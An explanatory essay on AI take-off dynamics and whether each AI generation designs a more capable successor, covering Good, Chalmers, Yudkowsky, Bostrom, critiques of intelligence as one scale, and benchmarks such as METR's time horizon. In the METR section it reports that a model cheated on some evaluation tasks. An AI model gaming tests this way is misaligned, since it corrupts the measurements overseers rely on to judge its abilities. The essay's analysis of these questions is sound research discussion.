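# Take-off dynamics and the ladder picture of intelligence: does each AI generation design a more capable successor?

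## What is the argument that AI will design ever more capable AI?

The ladder picture of intelligence is the view that AI will become more capable as each system designs a more capable successor. People would have to build only the first system. A machine that designs machines better than people do would design an even better designer, and so on, until machines far exceeded human ability. The take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and researchers disagree about its speed and shape. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a take-off slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days.

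For about half a century, the idea that AI would design ever more capable AI appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. Now the companies that build AI discuss it as something they may bring about. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company, which makes the Claude models, was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Anthropic thinks the trend, taken far enough, points to a system that designs its own successor without human help, though it adds, "We are not there yet". The classic argument is mostly about a separate question, whether runaway growth would follow if the trend did get that far.

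### Good's argument

The argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work "designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The most often quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later authors date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to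 make.

The passage is only three sentences long and leaves a good deal out. Written as premises, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Some machine reaches the level of ability at which it can design a machine better than itself.
2. Designing machines is one of the abilities that improve from one machine to the next.
3. A gain in ability yields a gain in the successor at least as large in proportion. A machine 10% better than its predecessor can build a successor at least 10% better again.
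4. The machines can repeat the step many times.
5. The steps are quick.

The first two follow almost directly from Good's definition. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later supplied the one small missing step. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than people, then it can design something better than anything people can design, and therefore better than itself.

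Good did not argue for the remaining premises, and each of them matters. If the gains shrink from step to step, the chain may continue forever without reaching a remarkable level of capability. Energy or physical limits could also end it after, say, three rounds. And if each round takes twenty years, progress will be slow and people will have plenty of time to react.

A parody shows how much Good's argument depends on unstated premises. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, credits it to a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley. The parody defines a superteacher as a teacher whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". This follows Good's wording, yet hardly anyone would expect the conclusion. Chalmers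 thought it unclear that we can train a superteacher in the first place. He also doubted that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, since the limits of the human brain may make the gains shrink. Someone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody has to explain why designing AI differs from teaching on these points. It may differ because engineers can enlarge a computer but nobody can enlarge a pupil's brain, though that is an empirical claim that doesn't follow from Good's definition.

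### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers's 2010 paper gives the most careful version of the argument. It defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is that there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. Chalmers deliberately set loose time limits of centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also added the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

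Chalmers argued for the first step on the grounds that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Later events have supported this step more than the others. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades.

The second step, from AI to AI+, depends on what he called an extendible method, meaning a way of making AI that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible because doing it better does not produce cleverer children. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because past a certain point, copying a brain more exactly does not make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning is probably extendible, because if a learning algorithm produces a human-level system, engineers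 can improve the algorithm or let it learn for longer.

The third step is Good's intelligence explosion, which Chalmers laid out as a mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the chain can create another that is better by at least δ, then AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and the chain eventually passes any given level, including AI++. The induction is sound, but it needs a reason to believe that every system can create one that much better. For this, Chalmers relied on a proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

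The thesis only has to hold until AI++ is reached. If that takes a hundredfold increase in intelligence and each generation improves on the last by 10%, 49 generations are enough. The argument also does not strictly depend on "intelligence", since any ability that feeds its own improvement, such as programming, could take its place. Whether abilities fit on a single scale is a separate problem.

Chalmers offered thin evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observed that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. This is suggestive, but it is a single anecdote about an extraordinary man who could draw on several centuries of mathematics, and it doesn't show how the next increase in ability would compare with the last. Chalmers did not claim otherwise.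 In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis, because he suspected that the success of the whole argument might depend on it.

### Why a better successor every time is not enough

Even if each AI system designs a better one, simple arithmetic shows that an intelligence explosion need not follow. The table compares three hypothetical chains, each starting with a system whose ability is 100 on a scale that everyone accepts. In one, the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before. In another, every gain is 10 points. In the third, every gain is 10% of the level already reached.

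| Generations | Gains that halve | Gains of 10 points | Gains of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 121 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 130 | 133.1 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 200 | 259 |
| 50 | just under 120 | 600 | 11,739 |

Every system in the table designs a better one, but gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20 points, however long the chain. The three columns look the same in the first generation, and after two generations measurement error could still hide the gap between them.

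The fixed gains of 10 points in the middle column eventually pass any level, so they satisfy Chalmers's induction as literally stated, but each gain is a smaller share of the level before it. Only the last column has the proportionate growth that people mean by an explosion. Even there, at one generation a year, ability doubles only about every seven years, which is slower than many technologies have improved, so an explosion in the ordinary sense also requires the generations to follow one another quickly.

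Chalmers himself gave the series of halving gains, and he called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He thought it more likely in practice that the obstacle would be people, or the machines, choosing not to build the next system. The philosopher David Thorstad goes much further in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that Chalmers and Bostrom both rest the case for explosive self-improvement on assumptions about growth that neither has adequately supported. This seems a fair description of Chalmers's 2010 paper, which showed that proportionate returns would be enough to reach superintelligence but did not measure whether returns are proportionate.

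### McDermott's theorem

The sharpest technical objection to the extendible method came from the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012), who argued in *Theorem (informal statement)* that no such method exists unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer that fast. Many scheduling puzzles are in NP because a finished timetable is easy to check, even though finding one may be hard. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, and if they do, McDermott's theorem implies that no extendible method exists.

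Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had written their own defence of the intelligence explosion, replied that the theorem did not address such an explosion. Under McDermott's definition of an extendible method, each improved program must quickly solve every solvable problem in one of the hardest classes in NP, up to a size that grows with each improvement. An intelligence explosion requires programs that vastly outperform people, and a program can schedule better than any human without solving every possible timetabling problem. Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P probably does not equal NP but thought that this made no difference to the argument. Muehlhauser later reported that McDermott had accepted the rebuttal.

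McDermott also raised two simpler objections, that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit and that no method is extendible without end. Chalmers replied that the argument stipulates a gain of at least δ at every step, which rules out a shrinking series, and that it uses extendible methods only for the short move from AI to AI+. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. His reply is logically correct, but stipulating that the gains stay large does not make them so, and McDermott's worry about shrinking gains remains.

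### Returns on thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, treated the dispute as a quantitative question about investment. If an AI uses mental work to improve its own mind, through better algorithms or faster computers, how much additional mental work does it gain that it can reinvest in the same way? Yudkowsky called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

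Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to is called k, and the reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's pile ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled in intensity every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction could not grow without them. Yudkowsky noted that if the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same return per cycle can therefore lead to slow growth or a disaster, depending on how long a cycle takes. He added that uranium is not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy.

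Yudkowsky then sketched what different values of the return k would mean for AI. If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle", in which good ideas become exponentially harder to find and work w yields an improvement of only log(w). A million units of work would yield 6 units of improvement (in base 10), and adding those 6 to the original million would raise the yield only to about 6.000003, so reinvestment would be pointless. If k is a little above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental labour and economic growth speeds up, but no single system gets far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the cycles are short, there is an explosion. The argument for expecting an explosion is that an AI could use its discoveries to give itself a larger or faster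 brain, which people have never been able to do.

Yudkowsky leaned towards the explosive case, but his more lasting contribution was to propose that each side state its curve of returns precisely enough for historical evidence to refute it.

Bostrom put much the same thought into one line the following year. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance:

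dI/dt = O / R

Here I is intelligence, O is the effort going into improving the system, and R is how hard the system is to improve. If a human team of fixed size supplies the effort and R stays constant, intelligence grows linearly. If the system does the work itself, so that O grows in proportion to I, and R still stays constant, growth is exponential. But if R also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and growth is linear again. If R rises faster than that, progress slows down.

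Bostrom expected effort to surge around the time that machines reached human level, so he took a fast take-off seriously. The formula's weakness is that he did not define intelligence in a way that would let anyone measure I. Without that measurement, recalcitrance can be whatever number makes the two sides of the equation equal. The equation helps two people find where they disagree, but it does little to settle who is right.

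### How companies make a model, and where AI can help

Good pictured one machine designing another, which is not quite how anyone makes AI today. A current model is a neural network, a large collection of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers choose the layout of the network and the data used to train it, but a program they write adjusts the weights.

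Much of the work is running experiments. A researcher with an idea, such as a new layout or a new way of filtering data, tests it on small models because full-sized runs are too expensive for untested ideas. The ideas that work are then used in pretraining. The training program has the network predict the next piece of each passage in an enormous quantity of text and other material, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This can take many thousands of chips weeks or months.

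Pretraining produces a model that predicts text well but is not yet much of an assistant. In post-training, engineers train it further on examples of good answers, and then on tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A person, another model or an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers increasingly improve their models at this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report. After testing, the company deploys the finished model, which means running it for customers and its own staff.

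AI can help at each of these points, and it began doing so years ago. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists some cases. In 2016 researchers used AI to find better rules for adjusting the weights. In 2022 others used it to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the arithmetic that takes up most of a training run. By 2026 AI was writing code for new AI systems and running rounds of experiments to improve them. Models can also write training examples and grade one another's answers.

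*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reduces the argument to a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable for a given amount of computing power, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The key number is how much a one-unit gain in one generation's capability adds to the next generation's. It puts Good's missing premise about proportionate gains in a form that someone could try to measure.

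The loop also depends on inputs missing from Good's argument: human researchers, data, and computing power for training, experiments and running the AI that does the research. These inputs complicate the ladder picture, because a new model may beat the last one thanks to more chips and data, while the older model contributed some useful code. In that case, it would be an overstatement to say that the older model designed the new one.

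### Four terms that people confuse

The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) causes the most confusion. Cunningham and colleagues trace its popularity, and probably the term itself, to Yudkowsky's writing from 2001 on. Anthropic uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used it for the early signs, reported by Anthropic, of AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". RSI is therefore already under way by Axios' definition but has not happened by Anthropic's. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly, for any contribution by AI to making better AI, from a small part of the work to all of it. This broad sense is more useful because it assumes nothing about speed or autonomy.

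Full automation of AI research means AI does all the work that human researchers now do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from AI being able to do all that work. Even if AI could match human researchers at equal cost, companies might keep employing people because of regulation or slowness to change.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no increase in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. "Intelligence explosion" usually means, loosely, a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase more strictly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chalmers's sense does not require infinite capabilities, and hardly anyone expects a real machine to reach them.

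Cunningham and colleagues fault Good for assuming that a machine able to do the design work would lead to an intelligence explosion. A company could hand all of its research to AI and still find that each doubling of efficiency took longer than the last, because the easy ideas had already been found. Each advance could also speed up the next while people still did part of the work, provided that AI's share was productive enough.

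In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. In June, he described a future in which each version of Claude builds the next without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Both forecasts are about who does the work, so they could come true even if each new model brought a smaller improvement than the one before.

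## Is intelligence one quantity that can keep rising?

The ladder picture assumes that AI systems can be ranked from less to more intelligent, with each successor above its designer. Claims about how fast intelligence rises also require a scale on which a gain of 10 points or 10% means the same thing at every level. Nobody has such a scale for intelligence, and some philosophers doubt that systems can even be ranked by intelligence.

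### The case against a single scale

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) that AI need not pass through a human-like stage on its way to superintelligence. The usual view is that developers will first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs like a normal human on cognitive tasks, and that superintelligence will follow soon after. Schneider thought that chatbots had already left this path. They worked across many topics and could handle images and speech, so they were general in a way that a chess program is not. They could write ten pages in seconds, but they also made up facts and flattered their users' opinions far more than most people do. Schneider calls a system with this mix of extreme skills and serious deficits a "savant system". Developers would have to dumb it down to make it human-like, and they have no reason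 to do so.

A defender of the ladder can accept all of this and reply that an AI system could still reach a human level overall with a very different mix of strengths, just as a hiker has to pass the three-quarters mark on the way to a summit, whatever the route. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this reply in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* because they think intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark.

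Measuring intelligence on a single scale would require listing the kinds of cognitive task, giving each a weight, scoring a system on all of them and combining the scores, perhaps with a heavy penalty for failing at something important. The result might be 3.56. A different list with different weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no principled way to choose between such scales.

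Suppose that system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 at interpreting video, while system B scores 60 in both. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 60. If video counts twice as much as mathematics, B leads by 60 to about 57. But a system C that scores 95 and 70 beats both of them whatever the weights. The weights affect which of two systems ranks higher only when each is better than the other at something. The objection therefore applies to a successor that gains in some abilities and loses in others, but not to a ladder on which every successor matches or beats its designer at everything.

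Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. This includes seeing, grasping objects and responding to emotions as well as solving puzzles. People fail at most conceivable goals, such as working out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. The paper calls AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us. Neither a high IQ score nor a silly mistake is therefore much evidence of a system's other abilities.

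### Useful concepts can be vague

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concede that intelligence is not a simple scalar quantity but argue that higher levels of it still exist. On the page *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that animal intelligence isn't a single number either, yet there is an obvious gap between humans and chimpanzees. They argue that a similar gap could open between AI and humans even if AI kept some weaknesses.

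The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, compares intelligence with physical strength. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and so on. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. The word "stronger" is still useful because different kinds of strength are correlated. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.76 (1 would be perfect) between the grip strength of a person's two hands, and 0.72 between verbal and math scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test.

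Alexander thinks this is enough to make the idea of an intelligence explosion coherent, though he doesn't claim that one will happen. He compares it to steroids locked in a box with a very tight lid, where anyone strong enough to open the box can become stronger still.

These replies work well for large gaps, but the ladder consists of small steps. Comparing a model with its immediate successor may be more like comparing Tyson with Schwarzenegger than Tyson with the grandmother. Over five or ten generations the order may be clear even if some individual steps are disputable. That is enough for the claim that machines will end up far above us, but Chalmers's proportionality thesis has to hold at every step.

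The more closely the abilities of AI systems go together, the less often their order is disputable. The research group Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on different benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories, so a model that does well at one kind of task usually does well at others. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes such correlations up. This makes the correlations a flawed test of whether today's rival models fall on one scale, but it tends to support the ladder picture, since it means that later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything.

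There are some signs that language models' scores on different benchmarks are becoming less closely correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied a method from human intelligence testing, where a single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Among eight language models from March 2023 to March 2024, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation across four benchmarks. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering, it accounted for 64%. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a split into separate factors.

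A strong common factor could have two different causes, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". The deep cause is a single underlying ability, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. The cause is contingent if the abilities are unrelated but developers work on each of them because their customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, weaker pattern, in which some models were good at multi-step computer work but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, and their developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding agents.

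Whether the world is deep or contingent matters more for the ladder picture than whether the scores fit on one line. In a deep world, an AI that improved its successor would improve all of its abilities together, while in a contingent world it would have to work on each ability in turn.

### Skill and the ability to learn

All of these comparisons treat intelligence as how well a system performs. The AI researcher François Chollet, who had argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion would not happen, instead defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. His definition takes into account the system's built-in knowledge, its experience, and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. Suppose two chess programs start with the same built-in knowledge, and one reaches a certain standard after a thousand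 games while the other needs a hundred million. They are then equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet controlled for experience because unlimited training can produce high skill in a system that hardly generalises.

Chollet presented learning efficiency as one useful definition of intelligence among many. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on his work, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers the whole intuitive notion. To measure learning efficiency, Chollet built the ARC-AGI benchmarks, abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle.

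A line of models could become steadily more skilled without becoming more intelligent by Chollet's definition. If each model outperforms the last only because it trained on more data, it learns no more efficiently than its predecessor. A skilled model could still do useful research, so skill alone might sustain the feedback loop for a while. But research leads to unsolved problems, and efficient learning would matter most for these because there are no examples to train on.

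### What if only AI research has to be ordered?

As Chalmers noted, the argument for an explosion can replace intelligence with any ability that feeds its own improvement. The obvious candidate is AI research. The critique of the linear model weakens this version much less, because the loop only requires systems to get better at designing AI, not at other tasks such as reading faces. People can also compare results in AI research without deciding how much mathematics should count relative to video. For example, one could give two systems identical chips for a month and see which finds the training method that reaches a fixed level of performance with less computing power.

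Such a contest would be imperfect because research requires several abilities, from writing code to judging which experiment is worth running, and unevenness among them affects how much AI can speed up the whole process. A month-long contest may also favour quick gains over ideas that take a year to produce results. Still, it would test a far narrower range of abilities than a measure covering all possible goals in all possible environments, and the outcome of the research would determine how much each ability counts.

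A ladder of AI research ability leads only to machines that are extremely good at AI research, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Reaching Good's machine requires either that other abilities rise along with research ability or that the research systems add them one by one.

The mathematical models of the loop raise a similar problem. Many of them track algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power a given level of capability requires. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, each no cleverer than before. For this reason, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the models' result as an explosion of labour. It also questions whether unlimited computing power would make current kinds of AI system good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a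 program can check, and performance may level off on other tasks.

### The same progress on different scales

Even with an agreed order, there would still be the matter of assigning numbers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates this with chess, where researchers usually express a program's ability as an Elo rating. Behind the rating is a simpler quantity, strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. Elo is a logarithm of strength, scaled so that every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten:

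odds that A beats B = strength of A / strength of B = 10^((Elo of A − Elo of B)/400)

Take a program that gains 100 Elo points a year, and compare each version with the original, ignoring draws.

| Years | Elo gain | Odds of beating the original | Chance of beating the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

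The three columns describe the same games, but progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, while the chance of winning has nearly stopped rising.

Changing the scale also changes how growth looks on the ladder. If ability rises by 10% a generation, from 100 to 110 to 121, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount each time. Even gains that halve each generation can look explosive on another scale. If successive systems score 110, 115 and 117.5 on a test with 120 one-point questions, the points they miss fall from 10 to 5 to 2.5, so the number of questions per mistake doubles each generation, from 12 to 24 to 48. The premise that a 10% better designer builds a 10% better successor therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the scale.

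Claims of growth faster than exponential have this weakness too. Growth is faster than exponential if the percentage growth rate keeps rising without limit. If a measure A grows as e^(0.05t²), where t is time in months, it gains roughly 5% in the first month, 16% in the second and 28% in the third. The logarithm of A is 0.05t², and its percentage growth rate falls over time. The same progress is therefore faster than exponential when measured by A, but not when measured by the logarithm of A.

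Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time mostly doesn't depend on the scale used. If a measure of intelligence A passes every finite number before some date, so does its natural logarithm, which passes 1,000 when A passes e^1000. The same holds for any two measures that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls "similar", meaning that neither can grow without limit unless the other does.

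The exceptions are measures with a ceiling. If a machine's error rate falls to zero on a certain date, its average time between failures goes to infinity on that date, while its reliability reaches 100%. The first mathematical description of a black hole similarly contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon

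AI progress looks roughly linear on one of its best-known summaries, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but exponential on another, METR's time horizon.

Epoch AI built the index because single benchmarks become useless once the best models score close to 100%. It combines 41 benchmarks, using the models that have taken more than one of them to work out which benchmarks are harder. The basic equation is:

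score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. With α set to 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, an evenly matched model scores 50%, and a model two units above scores 88%. Epoch AI fits C, D and α to all the known scores together, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The index has no maximum. A highly specialised model can get a low value despite being excellent in its field.

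The paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), found that estimated capability rose linearly over time, although the calculation used no dates. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the straight line depends on the method's S-shaped curve. The curve sets how many units separate a score of 27% from one of 88%, and a different curve can fit the data about as well. He considers this a fairly small problem for the overall picture. He worries more that people write new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the measure changes along with the models. For example, the index appears to rise faster in 2024, but that was also when developers released reasoning models and testers introduced many new reasoning benchmarks.

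METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI, measures a more tangible quantity, the length of the tasks an AI model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take skilled people two hours, though models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

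The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. The people whose times set the human baseline have little background on the project, like a new employee. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

METR also regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

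Lewis thinks the two measures show nearly the same trend on different scales, since the logarithm of the time horizon correlates well with the ECI. He suggests this is because the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. A steady gain in the difficulty a model can handle would then appear as exponential growth in the time horizon, and that growth would reflect how much longer people take on harder tasks as much as AI progress.

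Lewis supports this with two Claude models. Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the 426 minutes added by that one update would exceed all previous progress in AI. This is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to measure capability in minutes. It doesn't establish that the logarithm is the right unit, and Lewis doesn't claim that it is. He regards economic indicators as the least bad summary because people at least know why they care about them.

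A model could have an infinite time horizon without being generally better than people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likens the horizon to an average time between failures. If a system makes fatal mistakes at random, averaging one per 10 hours of work as measured by how long it would take a person, its chance of finishing a task drops to 50% at about 7 hours. At one mistake per 1,000 hours, the horizon is about 690 hours, and with no mistakes it is infinite. A system that made no mistakes would be perfectly reliable at the kind of task in METR's collection, however long the task. It might still be poor at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with less computing power.

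## Do the histories of minds, science and machines support the ladder picture?

No one has observed a long chain of AI systems each designing the next, so both sides argue from other cases of growing ability. Defenders of the ladder picture cite human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain led to enormous power over the rest of nature. Critics cite culture, toolmaking and science, which have not grown explosively even though each helps to improve itself.

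### Brains or culture

The evolutionary argument is mainly Yudkowsky's. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder to find than the last, natural selection should have taken far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor with a much smaller brain, to *Homo erectus*. It did not take ten times as long, though Yudkowsky admits that this comparison is very oversimplified. He also argues that because brains use a lot of energy, selection should stop enlarging them once a little more brain no longer justifies the extra energy. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for a few million years, and he takes this as a sign that the benefit of extra brain kept rising, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too.

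This is evidence about how hard intelligence is to improve, which Bostrom called recalcitrance. It doesn't show whether more intelligent creatures are better at designing their successors, because blind selection produced every successor and no early human designed one.

It is also unclear how much of the human advantage came from brains. The writer Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, thinks brains get far too much credit. Upright walking, nimble hands and vocal cords, together with a brain able to absorb culture, let people accumulate tools over many generations. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in the *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that every earlier leap in intelligence produced a new social unit of thinking rather than a better individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let each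 generation build on the last without rediscovering everything, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions, so a Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

The cultural account must be right about recent history. People 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, so nearly everything humans have gained since came from accumulated knowledge. But chimpanzees have had as long to accumulate knowledge and have hardly begun, so something about the human brain must have made the difference. Both accounts can be right if there is a threshold above which a species can retain culture and build on it. One speaker in a conversation that Vinding responds to proposes such a threshold and adds that there might be a similar one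 for self-improvement. Vinding replies that culture depends on many separate abilities, so he thinks a threshold on a single scale makes no sense.

If such a threshold explains the human case, even one made up of several abilities, the step from apes to humans is a poor guide to the next step. Crossing the threshold gave our ancestors access to culture, which a species can gain only once. AI systems trained on human writing have had that access from the start. They may have their own threshold, perhaps the point at which they can do research without help, but we can't infer from human evolution how much they would gain by crossing it.

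### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet made the best-known version of the cultural argument in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued that intelligence is situated, meaning that a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. He gave the examples that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence does not exist.

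The theorem is the weakest part of Chollet's case. Most of the possible problems it averages over have no pattern to find, and the real world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the chance of another head as:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151/227, or about 67%. Within a couple of hundred tosses, the rule predicts almost as well as someone who knew the coin's bias from the start, whatever that bias is, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts 67%. A person is more general still, because they would quickly see when a sequence simply alternates between heads and tails, which the rule never detects. This ordering makes sense even if none of them is good at every conceivable problem.

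Chollet's more interesting argument is that if the brain were what limits problem-solving, people with extraordinarily high IQs would have extraordinary power over their circumstances, and they mostly don't. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky pointed out that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. Human brains are all much alike, so we can learn little from the best of them about what is possible, just as the cleverest chimpanzee would have been a bad guide to whether people could reach the Moon. This seems right, but if differences between people are too small to reveal a ceiling, they are also too small to support Chalmers's proportionality thesis. His argument for it relied on the difference between Turing and an average person.

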